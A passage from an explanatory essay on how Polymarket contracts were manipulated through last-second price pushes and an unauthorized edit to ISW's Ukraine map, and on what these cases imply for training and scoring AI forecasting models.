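In August, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and from August 14 the average covered the final 60 seconds. With that average, a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. The unusual trading largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes against the favoured side no longer raised the other side's chance of winning. A group of 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million over 79 days made $8,000 over the next 79. The researchers had selected these accounts for their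 earlier profits, so some drop was likely anyway, but luck alone would hardly explain one that large. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract had shown little sign of manipulation even without averaging.

In November 2025, someone made an unauthorized edit to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) map of Ukraine, which Polymarket used to settle bets on which side held particular towns. According to 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the map briefly showed a Russian advance in Myrnohrad that had not happened, and a bet on the town's capture paid out before the advance vanished. ISW (2025) confirmed the edit and apologized for it. Its statement didn't mention betting, and the motive remains unproven. The incident shows that a single edit to a map can settle a yes/no contract, even if little or none of the town has changed hands.

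Averaging over time would have helped here too. If the contract had required the map to show the capture for several days, the edit would have disappeared too soon to count.

### From traders to trained models

Some of these problems are specific to people. A model answers every question it is given, so training has no equivalent of the thin trading that undermined the effect-size markets. Human risk aversion doesn't carry over either. When a trainer only subtracts the group's average reward, the update favours the highest expected reward, regardless of risk.

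Standard GRPO, however, divides by the standard deviation, which distorts forecasts in the opposite direction from human risk aversion. Starting from a 0.20 probability that inflation will exceed 4%, the risk-averse person reports 0.26, while the model's forecast drifts towards 0.

A model that learns from market prices, as Levy's did, also learns the market's biases. If the market overprices longshots, the model will too. A developer could first correct the prices by using resolved contracts to estimate how often events at each price happened.

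The work on consistent prices applies most directly to AI forecasting models. If a model answers ten threshold questions separately, its probabilities can be inconsistent, as can the prices of Kalshi's contracts. A developer can use Angelini's method to make the probabilities consistent, or avoid the problem by asking the model for one distribution and calculating every threshold and interval probability from it.

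Parallel markets also suggest a way to improve the log score for numbers. If inflation is 3%, the model in the running example gets the same log score as one that also gave 3% a probability of 0.35 but put the rest on 10%. Adding the log score for the coarse question "above 4%?" separates them, because the first model gave "no" a probability of 0.80 and scores another −0.22, while the second gave it 0.35 and scores another −1.05. The total is still strictly proper because honest forecasts do best on both parts. Like b in the parallel markets, the weight on each part determines how much the reward depends on getting the general region right and how much on getting the exact value right.
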